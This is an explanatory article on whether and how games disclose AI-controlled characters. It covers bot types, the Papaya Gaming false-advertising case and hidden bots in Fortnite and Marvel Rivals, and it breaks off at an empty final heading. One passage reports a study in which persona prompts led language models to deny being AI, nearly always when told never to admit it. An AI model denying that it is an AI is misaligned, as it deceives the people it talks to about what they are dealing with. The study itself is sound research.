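# Disclosing AI-Controlled Characters to Human Players in Multiplayer Games and Virtual Worlds

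## What counts as an AI-run character and what disclosing it can mean

In a multiplayer game or virtual world, many people share an online space and see one another as characters. Software also controls some of the characters. A bot is a character or account that software is controlling at that moment, whatever the technique. Disclosure is any means by which a person learns that they have met a bot, such as a tag above the character's head, a notice before the match, an answer to a direct question, or a list of bots after the match.

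Commercial games have mixed bots with people for years, and players have often known that bots were present. Epic Games' Fortnite team (2019) told players in advance that it was adding bots to the shooter that would "behave similarly to normal players". PUBG: Battlegrounds, in which up to 100 players compete to survive the longest, began adding bots in 2020. Its players knew that some matches included bots but had no way to tell which opponents were bots, according to the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (2026). A studio can therefore disclose that its game uses bots without letting players know whether a particular character is one.

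### Four kinds of character

A disclosure can correct what players believe a character is or leave that belief unchanged, so for disclosure it is more useful to sort AI-run characters by that belief than by technique (fixed rules, search or a trained model), as programmers might.

A non-player character, or NPC, is part of the game's fiction. Irvin, Bhargava and Knox give shopkeepers and quest-givers as examples in *AI Companion Legislation in the United States*. Traditionally, NPCs spoke from dialogue trees, in which the player picked a line from a menu and the NPC gave the reply a writer had attached to it. Players using these menus know that no person is controlling the NPC.

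A seat-filling bot takes a place in a match that a person could have filled. It moves and fights like a player's character, so other players will assume a person controls it unless something marks it as a bot.

An AI agent is a bot in which a trained model chooses the actions. Here it acts for somebody, such as a company with something to test or sell, or a player who is away from the keyboard. Other people may mistake it for the account's owner, or for a stranger who isn't working for anyone. Simple scripts have long acted for players in a similar way. In World of Warcraft, an online fantasy game with thousands of simultaneous players, some people run programs that gather resources for them, and the publisher bans players who do this, as jcoops-dev recounts in *Playerbots & AI-Powered Game Characters*.

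A language-model character composes its speech live with a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. PUBG's publisher, Krafton, tested one named Ella in June 2026. *PUBG Launches Beta Testing for New Ally Duo Mode Featuring AI Companion* (Таран, 2026) describes Ella as a teammate who understands spoken commands, collects equipment and discusses strategy. Fortnite had a talking Darth Vader, which Epic built with Google's Gemini model and a synthetic copy of the actor James Earl Jones's voice. Krafton announced Ella as an AI, and players are unlikely to mistake Darth Vader for another human player. However, *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which synthetic speech gave listeners a stronger sense of a person than text did, even when they knew that the speaker was artificial.

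The four kinds are roles, and one piece of software can fill several of them. *XRL-Bench* (2024) lists NPCs, boss monsters and matchmaking bots as separate components of a game, but it also reports that the Chinese company NetEase has trained bots for its games by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score). A seat-filler may therefore be a learned model. Krafton's head of game AI research said in July 2026 that the technology behind Ella could range from just filling a seat to playing as well as a person, as 곽 (2026) reported in *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"*.

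The roles differ mostly in what players will accept from each. A bot that passes for a player becomes more convincing if it beats the final boss. But jcoops-dev observes that the story would stop making sense if the shopkeeper from the first act beat the boss before the player did.

### "AI" and "not human"

The terms "AI character" and "character with no human behind it" mean different things, though people use them interchangeably. The difference matters for any rule about disclosure.

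Playerbots is a fan-made add-on for private World of Warcraft servers, which are unofficial copies of the game that hobbyists run. The add-on registers fake accounts, creates up to ten characters for each, and can log in as many as 10,000 characters at once. A simple decision tree controls each character, making it walk towards a quest if it has one and attack if enemies are near. The bots also broadcast chat messages, form groups and queue for battles against other players. None of this uses generative AI, though a separate module can connect the bots to a language model so that they answer when someone speaks to them. A player who met a basic bot without talking to it could easily take it for a person.

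How simple a script can be and still pass for a human player depends on the game. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, point out that in rock-paper-scissors every move is as good as any other, so even choosing at random is a legitimate strategy and the moves don't reveal that a machine is playing. More complex games offer more clues, such as perfect aim or instant reactions.

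A studio that ran only scripts could therefore tell its players "we use no AI" even if scripts controlled half the characters in the lobby. That would be true on one common meaning of "AI" but false on another, since the games trade has always called its NPCs and bots AI, as the German law firm Härting notes. Conversely, a character can use AI and still have a human player, who steers it while a language model writes its chat. For most of the purposes below, players need to know that a character is not human, and "AI" is at best a rough stand-in for that. Some lawmakers regulate "bots", while others regulate "AI systems" or "companion chatbots".

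### Why studios add bots

The simplest reason for using bots is a shortage of players. A 100-player match needs 100 people who want to play the same mode in the same region at the same time, preferably with similar skill. PUBG's *Dev Letter* (2024) says bots may stand in when too few people are available, for example at off-peak hours. In the shooter Battlefield 6, bots enter only when a match takes too long to reach 24 players a side, and each leaves as a person joins. The game's lead, David Sirland, said the alternative in thinly populated regions was waiting "possibly forever", according to GamesRadar+'s *Battlefield 6 lead says "stick it out" on bots*. He was responding to players who quit as soon as they saw bots, which leaves more places for bots to fill.

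Studios also use bots to help beginners. As a game ages, its remaining players get better and newcomers die early. PUBG's makers presented their 2020 bots as a way to make a three-year-old game more welcoming to players struggling against veterans, according to Video Games Chronicle's *PUBG Season 7 introduces bots on consoles*. The studio tuned the bots to play slightly worse than the average human. Fortnite players face fewer bots as they improve, and Epic promised to keep bots out of competitive playlists.

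Players who quit after losing are also a commercial problem. *EOMM* (2017), a paper with co-authors at the publisher Electronic Arts, treats this as an optimisation problem. Suppose c(i, j) is the risk that player i stops playing, say for a week, after a match against player j. The combined risk of pairing them is c(i, j) + c(j, i), and the system looks for the set of pairs with the lowest total. The risk depends on each player's current state, including recent wins and losses, so the fairest match is not always the one most likely to keep people playing.

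When humans play each other, someone has to lose. A bot can take the loss and will never quit over it, which makes bots attractive to studios and also explains why players resent them. Better matchmaking can also help keep players from quitting. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, by Mingliu Chen, Adam Elmachtoub and Xiao Lei, models players who leave after a losing streak and finds that good matchmaking greatly reduces the number of bots a game needs. The gain was smaller on data from an online chess platform, where their policy either raised engagement by 4% to 6% or cut the percentage of bots by 3%, compared with matching by skill. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026) gives the size of the data set as 5.4 million matches.

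Finally, bots can populate a world that would otherwise feel deserted. Świechowski and Ślęzak call this the "cold start" of a large online game, the period before it has enough human players to attract more. One fan filled a private World of Warcraft server with 1,800 bots that act and chat like people, as Miranda (2026) reported in *Esta versión de World of Warcraft no tiene humanos*.

These motives differ widely in how much they depend on the player not knowing. A bot shortens a queue whether or not it is labelled, and the fan with 1,800 companions knows exactly what they are. It is less clear whether bots that build players' confidence would still work if labelled. After bots arrived in PUBG, people spent about 50% more time in the game and played in teams about 28% more. The researchers credit the confidence that came from winning, and George Mason University's *Fake it until they make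 it* (2026) adds that the method works "as long as the humans are none the wiser". The figures don't establish that condition, because they describe play after unlabelled bots arrived and cannot show how much of the gain would be lost if the bots were labelled.

### The parts of a disclosure

"Tell players about the bots" leaves at least four things open.

The minimum disclosure is that a character is not human. A disclosure can also identify who runs the character, which is sometimes more important. *Analyst discovers thousands of bots in ranked Dota 2 matches* (Таран, 2026) reports that the analyst Ben Steenhuisen identified 24,779 bot accounts in ranked matches of the strategy game Dota 2 between mid-January and early May 2026, which he attributed to around eight networks. If one of those accounts were tagged "bot", an opponent still would not know whether the studio had put it there or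 an outsider had added it without permission. A disclosure can also state the bot's goal, which may be to win, to lose narrowly or to sell something.

A character can be honest about being an AI and still play its role in the story. Gausen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish identity from role. They argue that an AI must answer "Are you a human?" truthfully but may say yes to "Are you a maths tutor?", because an AI can tutor.

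It is also an open question who should be told that a character is AI-run. Opponents and teammates are the obvious candidates, but bystanders can overhear a bot's chat, and people deciding whether to buy the game may care how many of its characters are controlled by humans.

Gausen and colleagues distinguish between disclosing AI through labels in the interface, through technical tools that trace where content came from (such as hidden watermarks in audio), and through the model's own words. A label reaches people who wouldn't think to ask, but a company can leave it out and users stop noticing it. An answer from the model works without a screen but helps only people who ask.

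Relying on a character to say it is an AI when asked is less reliable in games than elsewhere, because game characters are meant to play a role. When the same researchers gave six text models a simple persona ("You are female called Jane who is 20 years old"), the rate of honest answers about being an AI fell from almost 100% to under 50% in most of them. An instruction never to admit being an AI pushed it below 1.5% in all six. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are no longer current, but a studio that relies on this method would still be wise to test its characters with their personas in place. The method does not work for scripted bots that cannot hold a conversation.

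Developers can also choose when to disclose. Fortnite's announcement came before anyone joined a match with bots in it. A name tag informs players when they meet the character, and a truthful reply informs them when they ask. Disclosure can also come at the end. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes a classroom game in which students and AIs chat under code names and look alike except for colour. The students vote out whoever they suspect, and a final screen shows who was human. An earlier reveal would have spoiled the exercise. In an ordinary match, a reveal at the end can still tell players which characters were AI-run, but it comes too late for anyone to refuse to play.

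### A tavern with five characters

Suppose two people, Ines and Paul, walk into a tavern in a fantasy game. A shopkeeper NPC stands behind the counter. The dice table needs three players, so the game seats a bot there under an ordinary-looking player name. A talkative traveller sitting by the fire is an AI agent that a company runs.

A shopkeeper that only sells rope from a menu needs no label. But if the studio connects it to a language model and a player starts telling it about her divorce, she may want to know whether a person or an AI is listening and who keeps a record of the conversation. Irvin and colleagues raise a similar question about an AI bartender that responds to whatever players say, including personal disclosures.

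Suppose Ines and Paul are playing an online dice game with a third player controlled by AI. The most useful thing to tell them is that this player is not human, since they can guess that the studio runs it. A note after the game might be enough if they are playing for fun. But if they are betting coins that cost them money, they need to know before the first throw that the player is a bot, and whether it can see their dice.

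The traveller is the difficult case. Suppose it praises a horse that its company sells. "I am an AI" would be true but would leave out the company's interest in the sale, which might change Ines's mind. If the traveller were instead standing in for an absent friend of hers, she would want to know that the friend wasn't reading her messages. Paul came over halfway through the conversation, so a spoken notice at the start never reached him, but a tag above the traveller's head would have.

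### Why disclosure might be owed, and why it might not

The simplest argument for disclosure is consent. People choose to spend time, and often money, on a game partly because of who else is there. The law firm Härting argues that people play online games mainly for other people, whether for company or competition. Hidden bots can make a nearly empty game look lively and draw players away from competing games that disclose their bots, which the firm thinks could count as unfair competition under German law.

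A second argument for disclosure is fairness between players, and it is stronger when the stakes are higher. A rank means less if the ladder is full of bots designed to lose, and in a cash tournament, such as those in the Papaya Gaming dispute, a hidden bot can affect who gets paid.

The worry with characters that talk is manipulation. Gausen and colleagues warn that people who don't know they are facing an AI may confide in it or trust its advice too readily, and that people who can never be sure may come to suspect everyone. In a game, players would then suspect humans of being AIs just for playing a little oddly.

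One objection to disclosure is that games are make-believe. Labeling every goblin would tell players nothing they don't know, and a character that keeps interrupting the story to say it is an AI damages the immersion players came for. Gausen and colleagues address this objection by asking for disclosure only when a user directly requests it. That protects immersion, but it does little for Paul at the dice table if it has never occurred to him that the third player might be a bot.

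Some players who only want target practice also lose nothing if their opponent is AI-controlled. Others in the same match may be trying hard to beat what they believe is a person, and the studio cannot easily tell the two groups apart. PUBG partly solves this by letting players choose modes that admit only humans.

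## Papaya Gaming's bots in cash tournaments

Papaya Gaming, an Israeli maker of mobile card and puzzle games, put bots into its cash tournaments from 2019 until at least November 2023. Customers paid to play and could not choose human-only matches, and Papaya told those who asked that it used no bots. A competitor, Skillz, sued, and in July 2026 a federal court in New York ordered Papaya to give up $719 million in profits. The lawsuit also revealed internal documents about how Papaya ran its bots and kept them secret.

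### How the tournaments worked

In games such as Solitaire Cash and Bingo Cash, players pay an entry fee to compete on their phones. All entrants get the same deck or layout, and the best scores win money. Skillz, which launched the first platform of this kind in 2012, mostly runs two-player matches. Papaya held tournaments with up to 20 entrants, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming*, and offered larger prizes.

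Skillz and Papaya both depend on liquidity, the industry's term for having enough customers of similar skill to fill a tournament quickly. New platforms lack it. Skillz spent heavily on attracting users to solve this problem, while Papaya filled unfilled tournament places with bots.

The bots were "essentially scores designated by Papaya's algorithms", according to the July 2026 opinion quoted in the legal blog post *false advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award*. They did not play cards, but each score came with a username and a profile, so it looked like another customer's result. This is about as simple as a scripted bot can be, and it needs no trained model. It is also hard to catch, because a suspicious player had only a name and a number to go on.

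In *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd et al*, Judge Denise Cote (2025) uses Papaya's own documents to describe two kinds of bots the company used. "Liquidity bots" took seats that no customer had taken. Without them, a customer who entered a 20-seat tournament at four in the morning might wait hours for 19 other people before finding out whether she had won. Papaya instead gave scores to the empty seats and closed the tournament. The customer got her result quickly and could spend any winnings on another entry fee, which a Papaya document gives as a reason for using the bots. dwo.co.il's *Skillz v. Papaya* points out that she could be the only human in a tournament with 19 bots.

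Papaya used "tailored bots" to control who won. It chose the rank at which a customer should finish, filled all the other seats with bots because it could not control a real opponent's score, and set the bots' scores to produce that rank. Someone on a losing streak might get a win to keep her paying for more tournaments, while other customers got a loss. The matchmaking in *EOMM* only chooses who plays whom, whereas Papaya's tailored bots fixed the result however well the customer played.

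### How many bots, and how much money

More than 13 million bots and about 11 million people took part in Papaya's tournaments between 2021 and 2024, so about 54% of participants were bots. Tailored bots operated in over 630 million of the 2.6 billion tournaments, or about 24%. The share was probably higher while the bots were running, because the total includes tournaments from 2024, when Papaya was no longer using them. Over half of the human players entered at least one tournament that Papaya had set up for them to lose, and about two-thirds (more than 7.3 million) entered at least one set up for them to win.

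The 54% figure is a headcount and doesn't measure how often customers met bots. The share of tournaments with bots is more useful for that. Bots played in about 90% of cash tournaments in early 2021, when Papaya most needed to look busy, and in roughly half just before their use ended in late 2023.

Papaya advertised $6.7 billion in prizes over the period and paid customers about $2 billion. Bots "won" the other $4.7 billion, or 70%, according to GamesBeat's *Skillz (now Firy) wins $719M judgment against Papaya Gaming*. That sum is not what Papaya gained, because bots paid no entry fees and so much of the prize money they "won" never existed.

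Suppose 20 people each pay $5 to enter a tournament, and the company pays out $85 in prizes and keeps $15, whoever wins. If bots replace 19 of those people, the company takes in only $5. It keeps that $5 if the bots win all the prizes, but loses $35 if the one customer wins a first prize of $40. The company may well earn less from such a tournament than from a full one, as Papaya argued in court. But it now has a financial stake in who wins, and it could use tailored bots to decide the result.

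### What Papaya told players and app stores

Between 2021 and 2023, suspicious customers wrote to Papaya to ask whether their opponents were people, and the company replied more than 200 times that "we do not use bots". It also told one of them that being able to control tournaments manually "would not be fair to other players". Papaya ordered its staff to pass complaints that mentioned "bot" or "AI" to management. The chief technology officer, Andrey Birman, had one suspicious player's account closed because the player "smells like trouble". Papaya also removed posts about bots from its Facebook group.

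As more customers noticed the bots, executives made the bot profiles look more human. One employee wrote that the bots' winning margins should be "smaller and less obvious to our players". Judge Cote cites all of this in an October 2025 ruling that denied Papaya's request to end the case without a trial. A judge deciding such a request must read disputed evidence in favour of the side opposing it, here Skillz. But Papaya did not dispute that it had used bots or that it had closed the accounts of two players who suspected it of doing so.

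Papaya's corporate witness called the denials "an unfortunate mistake" by an outside customer-support firm. Its executives declined to answer questions about the case, citing the constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. After the trial, the judge concluded that executives had directed the denials.

Gausen and colleagues call for a truthful answer on request, which would have covered these customers, since they did ask. Their opponents appeared only as scores, so they could only ask the company, which lied.

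Papaya also misled app stores and payment processors. It gave them certifications that its "skill-based" games would probably fall outside federal gambling law and most state gambling laws, without mentioning the bots. These businesses could have blocked its games or payments, so telling them about the bots might have protected players who never thought to ask. According to Skillz's complaint, Papaya's own promotion rules banned customers from using robotic or pre-programmed methods of entry.

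### The lawsuit and the attempt to collect

Skillz sued Papaya in March 2024 under a New York law against deceptive business practices and under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies sue over false advertising. To win under the Lanham Act, a company must show that an advertising message was false, explicitly or by implication, and was likely to influence what people buy. It must also show that the message circulated in interstate commerce and that it harmed the company or was likely to.

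Skillz's case at first depended on what Papaya's wording implied. In 2024 the court agreed with Papaya that Skillz had not identified any expressly false statement, according to Kelley Drye's *Game Company Hit with $420+ Million False Advertising Verdict*. But the court thought words such as "players" and "individuals" could imply that customers were facing humans. By October 2025 Skillz also had the denials and the internal messages.

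On April 23, 2026, a jury found for Skillz on both claims and awarded it $420 million in damages, about two-thirds of what its expert had estimated. The jury also advised Judge Cote on how much Papaya had gained. On July 27, she rejected Papaya's challenges to the verdict and ordered Papaya to give up $719 million in profits, which Skillz cannot collect on top of the $420 million. She refused Skillz's request to double the $719 million but added about $10.1 million in legal fees. If an appeals court rules out the award of profits, she would instead double the damages to $840 million.

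The $719 million figure came from Skillz's expert, the economist Jim Bergman. He compared the two companies at what he considered similar stages of growth and found that Skillz had spent 2.10 times as much as Papaya to acquire each paying monthly user. He then divided Papaya's yearly growth rates by 2.10 to estimate its growth without bots. A year of 100% growth, for example, would become one of about 48%. After allowing for costs, he put the extra profit at $719 million. Papaya objected that its cheaper growth could have come from a better interface, social media or loyalty programmes. The judge left the jury to weigh that objection because Papaya had not shown that any of these factors would materially change the result. Bergman's figure is a rough estimate of what concealment earned because he attributed the whole difference in cost to bots.

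Papaya said it would take the case to the federal appeals court, CTech reported. On August 3 it announced that a Tel Aviv court had temporarily halted collection. It also filed in Delaware under Chapter 15, the part of US bankruptcy law for cross-border insolvencies (O'Connor, 2026, *Papaya Files Chapter 15, Concedes It Can’t Pay $719 Million Judgment*). Papaya had about $151 million in cash and owed Skillz about $730 million, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Israeli court rejects Papaya Gaming debt plan to repay Skillz*. It offered to pay its creditors out of future profits, but the Tel Aviv judge refused to put the plan to a vote unless it included other sources of funding.

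In October the Delaware bankruptcy court barred Papaya from moving money out of its US accounts, except for certain routine payments that it must first cover with funds from abroad. The court found that Papaya had moved more than $70 million to Israel in the months before the trial. Papaya had not told the New York court, which was then considering whether to freeze the company's assets. The Delaware judge also found chief executive Oriel Bachar "not credible" on the transfers, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US* (2026).

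On November 17, the Tel Aviv court held a hearing on a revised plan. The judge stressed that it was important to keep Papaya in business and told Skillz, which opposes the plan, to propose a concrete alternative (שפיר, 2026, *תרנגולת שמטילה ביצי זהב*). Skillz's parent company, Firy (2026), had already warned investors that it could not say when or how much it would be paid.

### Papaya's defences

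Papaya argued that its advertisements never said there were no bots, and that "fair", "skill-based" and "players" could mean several things. Cote replied that the test is how a reasonable customer would understand the words in context. Papaya's expert Randal Heeb had concluded that skill mattered more than chance in its tournaments, with or without bots. That may be true on average, but a customer in a tailored tournament could play brilliantly and still lose.

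Papaya also argued that bots are so common in the industry that customers "fully expect" them. In October 2026, Bachar was still defending non-human players as a common industry tactic in an interview with וייזברג (2026), in *מייסד פאפאיה גיימינג נלחם על האימפריה*. Skillz had commissioned a survey of 400 people who had played games of this kind. After watching one of Papaya's video advertisements, 45.8% thought that all the players were human, and 60% thought so after reading a description assembled from Papaya's own statements. Papaya's claim looks much too strong, but some customers may have expected bots, since a sizeable minority did not conclude that everyone was human even after reading the description.

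Papaya also disputed that the bots mattered to customers' decisions. In a second survey of 500 people, 51.2% said they would be unlikely or very unlikely to continue playing if they learned that some opponents they had taken for humans were bots. When asked whether they would stop playing, 66.8% said they were likely or very likely to. dwo.co.il cites only the second figure, but the first is an equally good measure, and the difference in wording changed the result by more than 15 points.

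The survey also asked the same people about waiting an hour for their results. With the two wordings, 40.8% and 54.8% said they would probably quit over the wait, only 10 to 12 percentage points fewer than for hidden bots. Papaya used bots to avoid long waits, so many customers would have disliked the honest alternative too.

Papaya objected that the survey measured anger at being deceived, not dislike of bots. The judge let the jury decide how much weight to give the objection. It matters more for disclosure than it did for the verdict, because people who learn that a company hid bots from them may quit over the deception even if they would have accepted labelled bots from the start. The survey did not ask about labelled bots.

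In its last major argument, about the money, Papaya said that its advantage had come from its bots, not its advertising, so the right comparison was with a Papaya that used the same bots and described them truthfully. The judge answered that such a company could not have existed, because payment processors and others would have refused to work with it and customers would not have wanted to play against bots.

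That answer is convincing for tailored bots, since few people would pay to enter a tournament after reading that the company might have decided they would lose. It is less certain for liquidity bots, because at least a third of survey respondents did not say they would probably quit. Some customers might have paid to play against openly labelled bot scores if the results came quickly. Gambling law might have been the larger obstacle to selling such a game openly.

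### Whether hidden bots turn a game of skill into gambling

New York law defines gambling as staking something of value on "a contest of chance" or on a future event outside the person's control or influence. A game can count as a contest of chance even if skill plays a part, so long as the outcome depends on chance "in a material degree". Companies like Skillz and Papaya say their games are not gambling because skill decides who wins. They also say that, unlike a casino, they have no stake in the result.

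Skillz argued in its complaint that hidden bots undermined both claims. When Papaya's bot beat a customer, Papaya kept the prize, as a casino would. Papaya also controlled when its bots won, so something other than the customer's skill decided the outcome. Skillz described this as randomness controlled by the house, according to Perkins Coie.

"Randomness" describes tailored bots poorly, because Papaya chose the result. These bots seem to fit the other half of the definition better, since the customer was staking money on a decision she could not influence. Liquidity bots are harder to classify. If a bot's score is set in advance at a reasonable level, a good player can beat it by playing well, so skill may decide the result even though the company still has a stake in it.

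The jury's verdict form covered false advertising and deceptive business practices, according to Chakraborty in *Mobile Gaming Fraud*. A jury could find that Papaya lied about its games without deciding whether they were illegal gambling, so Perkins Coie goes too far in writing that a jury has now credited the gambling theory. Gambling law came into the case mainly through the question of what would have happened if Papaya had told the truth. Cote thought that Papaya might then have faced the rules and taxes that apply to gambling companies, and that app stores and payment processors might have dropped it.

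### After Papaya removed the bots

Papaya's damages expert testified that the number of tournaments fell by only 20% after the company turned off its bots. The judge took this as a sign that Papaya was still benefiting from the customers it had attracted through false advertising, so she allowed Skillz's damages to include revenue from after the bots were turned off. The figure could also mean that the bots had contributed little to Papaya's success.

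The number of tournaments is a poor guide to how much people were playing. If 20 customers each enter a separate tournament against 19 bots, there are 20 tournaments. If the company removes the bots and puts the same customers together, there is only one. The count falls by 95%, although everyone plays just as much as before. A 20% fall in Papaya's tournaments could therefore go with less play, the same amount or more, depending on how many people the company put in each one. The number of paid entries, or of customers who came back, would be a better guide.

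The figure suggests that Papaya could do without bots by late 2023. Bots had been in roughly half of its cash tournaments, and Papaya replaced many of those with tournaments between people. This fits the idea that seat-filling bots are most useful to a young platform. It doesn't show whether Papaya could have grown so fast without them. Papaya's revenue rose from $163 million to $461 million in two years, while Skillz's fell from $384 million to $152 million.

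According to the July opinion, Papaya never disclosed its use of bots. Customers went from hidden bots to no bots, so the change did not test how they would have reacted to labeled bots.

### False-advertising law as a disclosure rule

Papaya pointed out that the Lanham Act imposes no general duty to tell customers about bots. According to dwo.co.il, the court answered that Skillz was suing over more than silence. Papaya had described its games as fair contests between people and had denied using bots when customers asked.

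False-advertising law therefore requires disclosure only indirectly. A company that implies customers will play against people must either provide human opponents or correct the impression. A company that says nothing about who is playing might avoid liability, but multiplayer games are hard to market without words like "players". The law also covers only claims likely to influence what people buy, which is easier to show when customers pay for a chance to win money than when the game is free.

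Skillz made similar accusations about bots in an earlier dispute with another competitor, AviaGames, but its $42 million judgment in that case was for copying its intellectual property, according to GamesBeat's *Skillz wins $420M judgment in lawsuit against Papaya alleging bot fraud*. The judgment does not establish that AviaGames used bots. The companies later settled for $80 million. Papaya accused Skillz of false advertising about how it matched players and kept bots off its own platform. The court rejected those claims in November 2025 because Papaya had not shown that it suffered any harm, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Skillz Defeats Papaya’s Counterclaims in Row Over Bots in Games* (2025). Rejecting the claims for that reason does not settle whether Skillz's statements were true.

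The money the court awarded Skillz, a competitor, goes to Skillz, so Papaya's customers had to bring their own case. Papaya agreed to settle that case for $15 million, about 2% of the Skillz award. The settlement covers people in the United States who deposited cash between January 2019 and September 2024, according to *$15M Papaya Gaming Settlement Ends Class Action Over Alleged Use of Bots*.

Skillz also asked the court to ban Papaya from using bots. On July 29, 2026, the judge refused because the case was about false advertising, not the use of bots itself. Skillz had also proposed that, for six months, every customer see a notice before playing. It would have said that Papaya had used bots and denied it, and that a jury had found the company liable for false advertising.

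The judge refused this too. Skillz had not shown how many current customers had seen the false advertising, which had ended more than two years earlier. She also thought the notice would promote Skillz over other competitors and burden customers with reading about old events. These are reasonable objections to a notice for everyone, but a private message to each customer who had played in a tailored tournament would have avoided most of them, provided Papaya still had the records.

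Papaya has not volunteered the information either. Three days after the jury's verdict, Bachar (2026) assured customers in *To Our Players* that the company operates with "fairness, transparency, and respect for competition". He mentioned litigation with a competitor but not bots.

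## Unlabelled bots in Fortnite and Marvel Rivals

Fortnite and Marvel Rivals are free to play, and ordinary matches have no entry fee or cash prize, so hidden bots do less harm to their players than to Papaya's customers. The bots can still mislead players about their own skill and who they have been playing with. Epic told Fortnite players in 2019 that it would add bots, but NetEase made no such announcement for Marvel Rivals, whose players worked it out for themselves.

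### What Epic has said about Fortnite

The Fortnite team's first announcement, in September 2019, presented bots as "a better path for players to grow in skill". Ten days later, Epic Games' *Matchmaking, Bots, Controls, and The Combine Update* (2019) answered some of players' questions. Someone who lost to a bot would then watch another remaining player rather than the bot. If no other people were left, the match would end. Epic was also considering a mode with only bot opponents. The company did not say in either post how many bots a match would contain, or whether players would be able to recognise them.

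Under the spectating rule, the character that beat you was probably a bot if the camera then jumps to someone else. But this only helps players who know the rule, and only after a bot has beaten them. Players who have been beating bots probably have the most mistaken beliefs.

GameSpot's *Yes, Fortnite Has Bots Now And No, They Aren't Very Good* reported that when the bots arrived that October, a player's first match seemed to consist entirely or mostly of them, and that it was unclear when they would appear after that. Epic has published little about the bots since. Its support page *Are there bots in Fortnite?* is still up, but the answer consists of links to the two posts from 2019. Epic's *Override Overclocked*, from late August 2026, described a new matchmaking experiment for groups of friends with different skill levels and did not mention bots.

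### How many bots there are in a Fortnite match

Players have tried to count the bots themselves. In 2021 a Reddit user, raz-friman, collected usernames from more than 10,000 matches and found dozens that kept coming back, such as "BadDuck51" (Park, 2025, *Games that try to sneak bots into multiplayer matches are automatically trash*). Such a list can help identify bots, but it misses any whose names aren't on it.

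Some of the more recent figures come from The Dub, a Discord tool that counts the real players in a lobby. In December 2024 Epic launched Fortnite OG, a mode that recreates the early game. Maldonado reports in *Fortnite OG tests reveal how many bots are in matches* that a leaker's test found only 12 humans among 100 players. Hours after that result spread, the leaker AllyJax ran another test and found 53 humans. Epic announced nothing, and Dexerto's *Fortnite sneaks in major update* treats the increase as a quiet fix. That may be right, but the number of bots also depends on the players' skill. Insider Gaming reported one leaker's figures of 90 bots in low-skill lobbies and ten in high-skill ones, so two tests could give very different counts even if Epic changed nothing.

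The most striking figure, 92 bots out of 100, is a maximum. Engadget's *OG Fortnite may have as many as 92 bots per match* reports AllyJax's 2025 claim that Epic had lowered the minimum number of humans in an OG match from 25 to eight. We can infer almost nothing about the usual match from that minimum. Park blurs the difference between a maximum and an average when he writes that the "average" lobby can consist of "up to 90% bots".

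*Epic ma problemy?* (Berlik, 2026) reports the best available figures for a typical match, based on community data gathered with a Discord bot. Standard matches in earlier seasons had about 58 to 65 real players, so 35% to 42% of the characters were bots. After a new season began in August 2026, some matches had as few as 25 real players. Epic has not confirmed these figures. They support the claim that bots often fill a large but widely varying share of a Fortnite lobby, but they don't support any single percentage for the whole game.

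### PUBG's announcement

PUBG's developer, PUBG Corp, was more forthcoming when it added bots in 2020. TechRaptor's *PUBG Update 7.1 Adds Bots To Public Games To Balance Skill Gap* reports that the company explained how it had tried to copy the way real players move, shoot and loot. It told PC players that bots would appear only in normal matches, never in Ranked matches or human squads, and that they could not yet jump or throw things. Destructoid's *PUBG is testing Ranked mode on PC and bots aren’t invited* reports that the company also called bots a "controversial topic among the community".

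When console players complained that bots were filling their matches, PUBG Corp replied that it did "not want matches being overrun by bots". It wanted a day or two of data before changing the balance, because the number of people online varies during the day (quoted in DBLTAP's *PUBG Corp Responds to Feedback About Bot-filled Matchmaking in Console Games*). So PUBG's players knew why the bots were there, where they would meet them and what the bots could not do, but not which opponents were bots.

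### How players found the bots in Marvel Rivals

Marvel Rivals is a shooter in which two teams of six play as Marvel superheroes. It drew more than 20 million players in the two weeks after its December 2024 release. Soon a Reddit user called ciaranxy claimed that the game was secretly giving easy wins to people who kept losing. Push Square (2024) called the report "fairly conspiratorial".

After more than a week of testing, ciaranxy concluded that bots appeared in Marvel Rivals' casual mode, Quick Match (which players call Quickplay), but not in Competitive. After two losses in a row, a player was very likely to land in a match where four humans and two bots faced six bots. Every bot account was at level 1. Bot profiles had "restricted" access, whereas humans who hid their profiles had "limited" access. Players who left one of these matches got a penalty.

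Morgan Park tested the claims for PC Gamer's *Evidence mounts that Marvel Rivals stealthily places losing players in bot matches*. He looked up the profile of everyone in his matches and at first found none marked "restricted". To lose without giving up, he played Spider-Man, a hero he is bad at, and lost three matches in a row against people. In the fourth match, which he won, all six opponents had restricted profiles and names like "LanettMa", and none was playing on a console. The four whose levels he could see were at level 1. One opponent pulled him out of the air with great skill and then barely attacked.

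Each sign is weak on its own, except perhaps the restricted profile. A level 1 account could belong to a beginner, and plenty of people choose silly names. But ciaranxy had published the list before Park played, and the signs appeared together in one match after being absent from the earlier ones. They also don't depend on how well the opponents played, which makes them better evidence than a feeling that somebody moved like a robot. Insider Gaming reported a test in which another player used Invisible Woman's shield to block the enemy team's path. Four of the six enemies stood still until the shield disappeared, while two got past. This suggests something was odd about the team, but the test would be a poor way to identify an individual bot.

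The evidence for bots in Quick Match is therefore strong, but the evidence that two losses trigger a bot match is weaker. Park's test covered a single losing streak, and the bots appeared after three losses, although he later wrote that two were enough. By late 2025 a player was reporting bot matches after one loss and even after a win, according to VideoGamer's *Marvel Rivals has ruined its core mode due to ghost lobbies*. NetEase may have changed the threshold, or bots may by then have been filling empty places too. The game had lost around 85% of its PC players since launch, according to FRVR's *Marvel Rivals’ bot problem is getting worse*.

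### NetEase's silence

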